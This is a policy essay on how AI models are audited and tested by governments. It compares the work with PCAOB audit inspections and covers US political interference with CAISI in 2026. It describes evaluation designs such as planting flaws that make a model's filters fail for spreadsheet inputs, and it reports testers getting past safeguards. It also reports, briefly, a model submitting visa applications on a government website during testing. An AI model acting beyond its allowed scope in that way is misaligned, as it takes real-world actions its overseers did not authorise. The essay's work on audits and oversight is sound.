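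AI may also be easier to learn from after release than stents were. A developer can record how people misuse a model and fix some weaknesses within days, whereas a surgeon cannot easily replace a stent. But developers would learn little about rare catastrophes from records of ordinary misuse, and they generally get no records from downloadable models.

### An experiment that could settle the question

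An AI regulator could test the effect of public employment directly by randomly assigning audits to three kinds of team:

- government examiners
- private auditors whom the regulator selects and pays
- private auditors whom the developer selects and pays

Comparing the first two groups would show whether the employer matters. Comparing the two private groups would show the combined effect of selection and payment. All the teams would need the same access, deadline and standard, or the experiment would have the same flaw as the comparison of medical devices.

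The regulator would also need to know what the auditors missed. A small independent group could plant flaws in copies of a model kept out of customers' reach. In the running example of a model that can hack, the group might make the filters fail whenever a request arrives as a spreadsheet, or hide a worrying result in the developer's internal records. The auditors would know that some audits contained planted flaws, but not which ones. Emissions testing provides a precedent. In 2001, undercover investigators in Salt Lake City caught nearly 10% of stations testing one car in place of another.

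Suppose private teams chosen by developers find 50% of the planted flaws and government teams find 70%. The experiment would need to test each group on about 93 flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. With ten flaws in each audit, that means about ten audits per group, or 30 across three groups. The number needed would be higher in practice, because a team that misses one flaw is more likely to miss others. If ten developers each had two audits a year, the experiment could take two or three years.

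The regulator should record how many days each audit took, how much it cost and how many false alarms it produced. A government team that found more flaws but delayed every release by three months might not be the better choice. To study the effect of competition, the regulator could tell half of the developer-selected teams that they already had the contract for the next audit, and the other half that they would have to bid for it.

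Planted flaws can test only for weaknesses someone has already imagined. The regulator would have to later compare the teams' reports with real incidents to learn which teams were better at noticing new weaknesses. Developers might also refuse to take part, so a law might have to require them to.

A simpler option is to alternate public and private examiners at each developer, as bank supervisors alternate state and federal ones. In a similar arrangement, the FAA agreed in September 2025 to let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. If investigators later recorded the defects in each week's aircraft, they could compare the company's inspectors with the government's on the same product under the same rules.

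## Whether inspecting auditors improves audits

If competition for clients makes private auditors lenient, a board that inspects their work might make them stricter. New York's checks on emissions stations did not remove the effect of competition. But the PCAOB is a better test, because it has inspected the auditors of US listed companies since 2003 and researchers have studied the results closely.

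### What a deficiency rate measures

Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly. Most company accounts contain no serious error, so a careless auditor who approves them is usually right. Regulators and researchers therefore rely on indirect signs. The best known is the PCAOB's deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence.

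Inspectors mostly look at risky audits, so the share they find deficient is not the rate at which audits fail overall. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) and earlier reports show how much this selection can matter at one large firm. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors chose 138 of Deloitte's audits for their risk and found 21 deficient, or 15%. They chose another 45 at random or to study a particular topic, and found three deficient, or 7%. The PCAOB warns that its selection is not a representative sample and that results may not be comparable between firms or years.

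Inspectors also can't see the company's own books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts behind a deficient audit were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's trade body, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. That suggests most deficiencies are harmless, although inspectors will also miss some real errors without access to the books.

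### Why the rates fell in 2025

The Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. Their combined deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It fell again to 8% in 2025. The rate for all inspected firms fell from 46% in 2023 to 23% in 2025.

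The table gives the rates for each group of firms, as reported in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
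| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

Deficiency rates differed widely even among the six biggest US firms. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report that EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, while BDO's fell from 86% to 34%. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

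George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the firms improved this much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer puts the odds at 1 in 14,000 that chance explains the Big Four's latest improvement. Their rate would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued. Kramer suspects that the board, most of whose members the SEC had recently replaced, or the SEC itself may have removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. The four firms' reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, which could mean some firms contested their findings. Kramer admits this is speculation, because the process is secret by law.

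Some evidence points the other way. The inspectors' preliminary findings showed improvement in 2025, before the new chair took office in February 2026. Rates also fell sharply at smaller US firms, which have much less political influence than the Big Four.

The timing fits both explanations. Most of the audits inspected in 2025 covered financial years ending in 2024, so auditors probably finished most of them before Erica Williams stepped down as PCAOB chair in July 2025. Under Williams, the board had fined auditors $83 million in three and a half years, 76% of all penalties it had ever imposed in auditing cases, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. Those fines may have made auditors more careful, and a more lenient board may then have softened the reports.

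While US inspection results improved, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly worldwide in 2025, according to a survey by an international group of audit regulators (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*). PCAOB chair Demetrios Logothetis says the board is still working out what caused the US results (Jha).

### Comparing auditors with and without inspections

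Stronger evidence comes from studies that compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not.

Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States often use auditors in their home countries. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect those auditors, but some governments blocked the inspections. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that did not. The two groups' audits looked similar before the inspection program began. Afterward, the auditors who could be inspected more often warned that a client might not stay in business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The effect appeared even in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

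The main weakness is that governments that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits. More warnings could also mean that auditors had become more cautious without becoming more accurate. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, address that second problem using auditors' opinions on companies' financial controls. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in this work, auditors later issued more negative opinions, including warranted ones to clients whose accounts were misstated.

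*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) tests whether investors trusted company accounts more once inspections began. It measures how much a company's share price moved in the three days around its earnings announcement for a given gap between actual earnings and analysts' forecasts. If investors trust the accounts more, a gap of the same size should move the price more.

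One study compared US companies that had large auditors with foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the first inspections did not cover. After inspections began, the US companies' share prices responded almost 20% more strongly to earnings news, relative to the foreign group, so a surprise that would once have moved a share price by 1% now moved it by nearly 1.2%.

Congress had changed many other rules for US companies at the same time, so the researchers also compared companies whose auditors were inspected at different times. The PCAOB took three years to inspect all the small US auditors, and the response to earnings grew as the inspections reached each group. The increase was not concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, although those companies had the most reason to reassure investors on their own.

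The study is careful, but it measures what investors believed, and inspections could have reassured investors while doing little for audits. It covers the new system as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of inspections from that of the new standards and penalties. It also does not weigh the benefits against the costs. Two of its three authors had worked with the PCAOB as a research fellow and an adviser, though the board did not fund the study (Gipper and colleagues).

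Nemit Shroff found in a 2020 study that foreign companies raised more outside money and invested more after the PCAOB inspected their auditors. This suggests that the extra trust created by inspections had benefits beyond the audit. The evidence is less direct than in the other studies, though, because companies borrow and invest for many reasons and more investment is not always better.

These studies have different weaknesses but reach the same conclusion, so inspections probably did improve ordinary audits. None of them shows how often inspections prevent the kind of large fraud that led Congress to create the board.

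### What the critics say

A former board member makes the most detailed recent criticism in a 2026 article published by the Cato Institute, arguing that inspectors penalize auditors for missing paperwork even when the auditors reached the right conclusion by other means. The evidence offered is that companies have corrected their accounts less often over the past decade while deficiency rates have risen. The claim about deficiency rates is out of date, since they fell in 2024 and 2025. The decline in corrections could equally support the board, because one would expect fewer corrections if inspections had improved audits.

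The article also objects that 27% of the board's enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor matters such as late forms. But those cases brought in only 6% of the penalties.

Some auditors share the concern about paperwork. The accounting firm RSM told the board in May 2026 that inspections should ask whether auditors "exercised sound judgment in critical areas", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). RSM has an interest in easier inspections, but an audit can be perfectly documented and still fail to examine what matters. DeFond and Lennox noted that the auditors in their sample had skipped or done poorly on tests that might have found a weakness, but none of the deficiencies showed that an auditor had missed one that existed.

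Critics have attacked the board for both high and low deficiency rates. In August 2024, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce cited high rates as a sign that the board was struggling to improve audits (SEC's *Three from the PCAOB*). Two years later, Kramer took very low rates as a possible sign of leniency. Either could be right, because the rate depends on how strict the inspectors are and how good the auditors are.

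Inspections also cost money. DeFond and Lennox found that audit fees rose after inspectors reported more deficiencies, probably because auditors had to do more work. Small firms can struggle with the burden. Peirce criticized the PCAOB for accepting that a 2024 rule on individual liability might drive some firms out of the market, and for expecting those that remained to be "more capable". An earlier study by DeFond and Lennox gives the board's view some support. It found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that they had tended to do worse work than those that stayed. Losing weaker firms may be acceptable when hundreds of auditors remain, but not when only two or three do.

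Inspection reports have often been slow to appear. The board published the results of its 2024 inspections of the six largest US firms in March 2025, five months earlier than the year before. The next set did not appear until August 2026, well over a year after most of the audited companies had closed their books. In AI, a report that late would often describe an audit of a model that the developer had already replaced.

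Inspected auditors still miss frauds. PwC had been through several annual inspections by the time Colonial Bank, a large Alabama bank it audited, failed in 2009. For years, a mortgage lender had been selling the bank loans that were worthless or already belonged to someone else. A federal judge later found PwC negligent, partly because it had not designed its audits to detect fraud. One case cannot show how many frauds inspections have deterred, but in 2026 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, a US mortgage regulator, was still urging the PCAOB to focus more on fraud (Bloomberg Law).

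George Botic, then the board's acting chair, defended inspections in December 2025, telling accountants that investors would be worse off without them, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB*. Botic has worked at the board since 2003 and is not neutral, but the studies mostly support his claim. They also suggest that the benefit is better routine work, which is less than Congress hoped for after Enron.

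### When inspectors have to judge the test

PCAOB inspectors have detailed rules to apply. In Deloitte's 2025 inspection, they found that the firm had not tested any controls over the prices a consumer goods company used to record some of its revenue, and that one of Deloitte's samples was too small. For the untested controls, the report cites the exact paragraph of the auditing standard that Deloitte had not followed. Defending the board in 2025, Williams said that without people to keep the standards up to date, "there is nothing to inspect against" (Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair fights proposal to shut down audit regulator*).

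Inspectors of AI auditors would often have no such paragraph to cite. Suppose the private auditor of the hacking model tests it on a practice network, and the model breaks into two of ten computers. The auditor tested the release version, repeated every attempt and kept complete records. But it gave the model clumsy software tools, and with better ones the model would have broken into eight. An inspector who compared the audit file with the auditor's approved plan would find nothing wrong. To spot the problem, the inspector would need the skill to build a better test and access to the model to run it.

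The accounting evidence therefore applies best to the routine parts of an AI audit, such as testing the right version of the system and interviewing the right staff. Auditors are more likely to do this work properly if they know someone may check it.

Inspecting auditors' files could make audits worse when the tests are still immature. An auditor who expects criticism for poor records, but not for a poor test, has a reason to choose the test that is easiest to document. In accounting this mostly wastes time, but in AI it could also discourage auditors from trying unfamiliar attacks, which are hard to plan in advance and may find nothing for days. An AI oversight board would need some inspectors who can run their own tests, and its rules would have to let auditors depart from the plan for a good reason.

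### What an early AI board should measure

An AI board could check whether an auditor's conclusion was right by rerunning tests on the audited model with better tools or a new team. The most useful figure to publish would be how often a retest changes the conclusion. The share of audits with incomplete files would also be useful, but the board should report it separately.

The board should start retesting before its inspections begin, so that it has a baseline for later results. It should also choose some audits at random every year and report their results separately from those of audits chosen for their risk. Otherwise a change in selection could look like a change in quality. The PCAOB may soon face this problem, since its chair, Logothetis, wants to use audit firms' internal assessments to help decide what to inspect, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize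 Inspections Program* (2026).

Small samples would be a bigger problem for an AI board than for the PCAOB, which reviewed parts of 780 audits in 2025. Suppose an AI board reviews 20 audits a year and the number with serious deficiencies falls from eight to four. A difference at least that large would occur about 30% of the time even if audit quality had not changed. The board would learn more by measuring several things in each audit, such as how many deliberately planted flaws the auditor found.

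The board could test whether inspections improve audits by picking a random half of the year's audits, telling auditors in advance that it will inspect those, and later retesting all of the year's audits. Only results from the inspected half would count against the auditor. If auditors did better work when they expected an inspection, the retests should show it, although habits learned on inspected audits might carry over to the rest and hide some of the effect. The board would probably need several years of results, and might reasonably refuse to exempt audits of the most dangerous models from inspection.

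Given Kramer's suspicions about the Big Four reports, the board could also publish how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many it dropped after an auditor objected. It could give these totals without naming the developer or revealing how to attack its model. If the board had dropped nine of ten proposed findings, outsiders would at least know to ask why.

The board should also record the time from audit to inspection, and from inspection to fix, while the model is still in use. After a serious incident, it should check the audit to establish whether the auditor had tested for that weakness, missed it, or reported it to a developer that did nothing. There may be only a few such cases in the first years, but the board would learn from them which of its standards to change.

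## Political control of government model testing

An AI board's retests would do little good if a politician could decide which results the public saw. This risk exists whether officials test models themselves or supervise private auditors. Most of the evidence for it comes from the United States, where in 2026 the White House repeatedly intervened in the work of its own testing agency.

### Four kinds of political misuse

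Suppose a government agency tests the hacking model in the running example. Politicians could misuse the agency by:

- choosing criteria for political ends, such as failing the model because it criticizes the president
- favoring or punishing companies, such as delaying this model while clearing a rival's that got the same score
- suppressing findings, such as ordering the testers not to reveal that they got past the safeguards in an afternoon
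- using early access for the state's own purposes, such as letting spies exploit the software flaws the model finds before anyone fixes them

Outsiders would need different evidence to detect each of these. Anyone can recognize a political criterion if the government publishes its criteria. Outsiders can detect favoritism only if they can compare the results of similar models. They usually learn of suppression through a leak or a second tester, and they might never learn of misuse by an intelligence agency.

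### A director, a web page and a canceled signing

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. The Pentagon had already dropped Anthropic from a contract in a dispute over the company's safety restrictions.

The administration does not appear to have explained the removal publicly. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was still asking for the reason in an August letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Officials could reasonably have worried about Burns testing a recent employer's models, but they presumably knew about that job when they made the appointment.

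On May 5, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models to CAISI before release. The announcement had disappeared from the department's website by the following Monday, and the department gave no reason, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Some took the deletion as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Several federal officials had questioned whether the government should have early access, because foreign spies might try to steal the models from it.

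The testing seems to have continued after the deletion. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by late June the White House was urging Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models.

Meanwhile, the White House was working on a broader plan, which Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared to the FDA's approval of drugs. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026) calls this comparison misleading. The leaked draft asked, but did not require, developers to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch, and it ruled out mandatory licensing.

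President Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before it was due. He said the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the US lead over China. Görgen stresses that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, each spoke to the president between the night before and that morning. Zuckerberg and Musk run companies whose models the government would have tested.

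The concern that a 90-day wait would slow developers down was reasonable. But two of the three callers had a direct financial interest in the outcome, and they made their case privately after officials had spent weeks negotiating the text.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It cut the access period to at most 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Sacks called this a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases.

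The order sets up the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
2. The NSA's director decides which models reach the threshold and designates them "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask whether a model still in development would qualify.
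4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The official reason for this arrangement is cybersecurity. The best models can find flaws in widely used software faster than people can fix them, so the government wants time to protect hospitals, banks and its own computers. The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate repairs.

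Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that a developer can't refuse the NSA's label, even though sharing its model is voluntary, and that the label rests on a test the developer can neither see nor contest. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn its own model's score. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but officials could still use a label like this to justify using other powers.

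The fifth step also lets officials influence which companies get a powerful model first. A bank with early access can find and fix its weaknesses before its competitors fix theirs. The order sets no criteria for this choice, so officials could favor the companies most at risk or those with the best connections.

### An examiner that also spies

The NSA defends sensitive US government computers and also breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful for both jobs, but the jobs can conflict because reporting a flaw to the software's maker means losing a way into a foreign network.

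The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" limits on use but does not define them. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is a separate program, but it shows that the government wants to use these models as well as check them.

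Görgen argues that if the NSA secretly examines a model before its release, the examination only gives one country's intelligence services early access to the model and does not count as a safety review. Görgen also notes that the FDA must consult the public on its rules and defend its decisions in court, while intelligence agencies answer mostly to congressional committees that meet in private.

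Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, disagrees and said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access. The agencies could hardly warn the government about a new method of attack if they first saw it when criminals did.

No public evidence shows that the NSA has kept a software flaw for its own use after finding it in one of these tests. But this is the kind of misuse outsiders would be least likely to discover, and the order provides for no public reporting that would reassure them.

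### The halt to CAISI's reports

That same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on June 9 and linked it to growing concern about national security. It is unclear which reports officials considered dangerous, or why they could not have removed only the sensitive parts.

Republican senator Ted Budd objected within weeks. In a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he accepted that the NSA's expertise was "critical" but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside it and publish what it could. He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings and its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

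Khanna raised a narrower problem in his August letter, citing reports that CAISI had dropped Communist Party talking points and censorship from its latest published evaluations. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was supposed to test Chinese models for both and publish the results as appropriate.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

The most serious intervention came soon after the order, when Anthropic widened access to its Mythos and Fable models. The government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it shut the models down for everyone.

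The official concern was that Fable's safeguards could fail and let people use it for hacking. Londoño reports that another private company had raised the alarm, and that the government relied on verbal evidence instead of a report by expert testers. Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials beforehand and received assurances that the model was safe. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted.

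CAISI played only a small part. According to Transformer, its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its new director, Chris Fall, had received a briefing on the model's abilities. Commerce formally made the decision, but it resulted from a competition to influence the president among Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and others.

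Londoño thinks companies learned from the episode that they might face retaliation if they did not submit to the supposedly voluntary tests. Burns's removal and the Pentagon dispute make it more plausible that the White House was singling out Anthropic.

Other evidence suggests a real security concern. Anthropic was not the only company affected, since OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to help reopen access to Anthropic's models. When Fable returned, it had new guardrails and handed more requests to weaker models, so the controls may have made it safer.

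The government made a request to OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order. To judge whether that difference was fair, outsiders would need to know how the two models scored on the same test and what score triggers a restriction. The government has released neither, so even an official who had treated both companies alike would be unable to prove it.

### Two accounts of Chris Fall's departure

Fall resigned in July after three months in the job. A Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Khanna's letter first says that Fall resigned, but later cites public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall.

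The official account is plausible, since Fall had been advising Commerce's deputy secretary and took over in a hurry after Burns left. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so by early November, when Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was also running the center. Whatever the reason for Fall's departure, a testing agency without a permanent head is poorly placed to resist the White House.

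### The reports that still appeared

CAISI continued to publish after June. In July, it and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop hacking tools or carry out attacks during their tests.

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has since posted an item on GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, and published CAISI's guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to measuring how much AI increases what people can do.

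CAISI still publishes some model assessments, so the common claim that it has stopped publishing its research is too broad. These assessments seem to be mostly about Chinese models. There may be a good reason for this, because US developers share their unreleased models in confidence, whereas anyone can test a downloadable model. But as a result, the US government tells the public about the weaknesses of foreign models and keeps quiet about those of American ones. This could give a misleading overall picture even if every published finding is accurate.

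The companies' interests were not simple either. OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, although CAISI tests its models.

### The unpublished framework and the British testers

The White House finished the voluntary AI testing framework by the order's August deadline, and an official said talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*) and did not say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

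In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The official reason, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

A government might reasonably want to protect its own computers first, but UK AISI was also the outside tester whose findings appeared in the companies' own documents. If the US review had left UK AISI no time to test a model before its release, the White House could have withheld the only government results.

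The administration soon reversed the request, according to an October 11 Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal limited the damage, but it also confirmed how much British testing of American models depends on Washington's goodwill.

### Since late September

On September 29, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of checks in each company, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

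- controls on models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the auditors' reports

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. It resembles the private audit arrangement in Illinois, but lacks a law that makes the audit compulsory.

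Days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. They report directly to Trump and Wiles, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety standards.

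The Force took a firmer line on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications on a State Department website during testing. It declared that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents, but named no penalty for those that don't (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The Force began work that month with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so more changes may come by about February.

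CAISI also got a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's leaders to report informally to one of its own offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that upset the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

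CAISI had little influence over the export controls, and direct access to the White House might have helped its testers be heard. But an informal arrangement leaves no clear record of who asked for a change and why. If a tester's conclusion softened between the first and last drafts, even an auditor with access to the files might not be able to find the reason.

### Political tests in the United States and China

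The 2026 disputes were mostly about who tests models and who sees the results. The hacking benchmark measures something people of any party would want to know. A 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, comes closer to making a model's politics an official criterion.

An executive order that Trump signed in July 2025 allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogmas to avoid.

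Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 told agencies to collect documents from the seller, such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy, along with a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of the seller's own bias tests. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a pass mark. A seller that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

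China applies a political test to generative AI services offered to the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require these services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban, among other things, content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system or damages the country's image. A company whose service can influence public opinion must also assess the service's security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

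A technical standard from 2024 tells companies how to do the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and violations of socialist values. A national standard with the same basic approach replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, the company or an outside firm has to run three tests of the model's answers:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
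|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95%, or 285 of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5%, or 15 of 300 |

Because of the third test, a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The test must include questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss them in an acceptable way. The company must also check by hand at least 4,000 items drawn from its full training data. Under a separate rule, it must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.

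The company sends its results to the regulator's provincial office, which can test the model itself before the national office reviews the application. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its first application had failed for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers what to change and, after months, passed on the second attempt.

The Chinese system can restrict a company far more than the American one. An American developer that fails the neutrality test loses federal customers but can sell the same model to everyone else. A Chinese company that does not complete the filing cannot legally offer its service to the public. Governments also have a stronger claim to choose the software their own staff use than to decide what answers citizens may read.

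Even so, the American order gives officials considerable discretion. People disagree about what counts as neutral, and the only example named in the order is a cause that the order's supporters associate with the left. An agency that disliked a company could find a few slanted answers in almost any model. Large contracts might also lead a developer to adjust its model for all customers, because keeping a separate version for the government costs money.

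In its AI Action Plan, the same administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. The guide is voluntary, but the instruction shows how an agency's list of risks can change with an election. If CAISI ever licenses private auditors, whoever controls the list will influence what all of them look for.

China's filing system also shows that transparency alone does not make a testing standard good. Its pass marks are public and fairly precise, so people can see what the standard rewards. In that respect it is more open than the NSA's secret benchmark, but its criteria are still political.

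### What needs to stay secret

The security case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. Publishing the NSA's hacking exercises would let developers train models to pass them and show foreign governments which attacks worry the United States. A working method for bypassing a model's safeguards is also dangerous to publish until the developer fixes the weakness.

The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers could target federal systems that hold sensitive details about models. Agencies therefore have good reason to guard this material closely and store as little of it as possible.

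None of these arguments requires keeping the whole framework secret. The White House could say, without helping a hacker, how long a review lasts, which kinds of ability it measures and what follows from a high score. It could also have explained in general terms why it restricted Fable once Anthropic had installed new guardrails.

The Kimi K3 assessment shows that agencies can publish a worrying result about hacking without explaining how to repeat it. This case was easier than most because anyone could already download the model, and no fix would reach every existing copy. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, testers could delay publication to give the developer time to fix the problem. Security researchers do this with ordinary software, often allowing 90 days. AI testers might need a shorter limit, since the developer could replace the model within that time.

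A harder objection is that publishing results might drive companies away. As long as testing is voluntary, a developer that expects an embarrassing report can decline to take part, and the government would then learn nothing. The government may therefore have to keep some findings confidential to get access. But the findings a company most wants to hide are often the ones its customers most need, so confidentiality does more harm when the danger is greater.

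Officials who choose which results to release can also mislead the public without hiding everything. A public log of every completed test would make that harder. It could list the model, the version, the dates and whether the agency had withheld the result, so people could see if one company's failures were always kept secret. A second tester with its own right to publish would also help, so the request about UK AISI mattered more than its short duration suggests.

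For the hacking model, the testers might write in the log that they examined the release version for three weeks, got past its safeguards in less than a day and told the developer before launch. They would not describe the attack. A hospital could use the entry to decide whether to update its software sooner, and a reporter could ask the developer why it released the model anyway.

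## Legal protection against political control

A public log of test results would help only while officials kept publishing it, and no statute requires CAISI to publish anything. Congress could protect an AI testing agency or oversight board with a mandate in law, fixed terms for its leaders, its own funding, a duty to publish, appeals to the courts and a second body with enforcement powers. The PCAOB has had some form of each protection since 2002, so its history is the best available test of how well they withstand political control.

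### A mandate in law

Only Congress can abolish a body it created by statute. In 2025, House Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB. The House Financial Services Committee advanced a budget provision to move the board's work to the SEC, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, thought his agency could do it (Thomson Reuters, *Chair Atkins SEC Could Handle PCAOB's Work*). The SEC asked for an extra $100 million to take over duties that cost the board about $400 million a year (Securities Lawyer 101).

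Six former board members objected, pointing out that overseeing auditors is the PCAOB's only job, while the SEC has many other responsibilities, and that rebuilding the board's work inside the SEC would take years.

The plan failed in June 2025, when the Senate parliamentarian struck it from a Republican budget bill on procedural grounds, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, while an ordinary bill would have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The statute did protect the board, but mainly because laws are hard to repeal.

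CAISI has no such protection, since no law sets out its role. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do so, and would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, from about $15 million in 2026, a third of which was a loan. According to Transformer, some lawmakers wanted closer to $100 million, but House rules kept them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that the Act would let CAISI do its present work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

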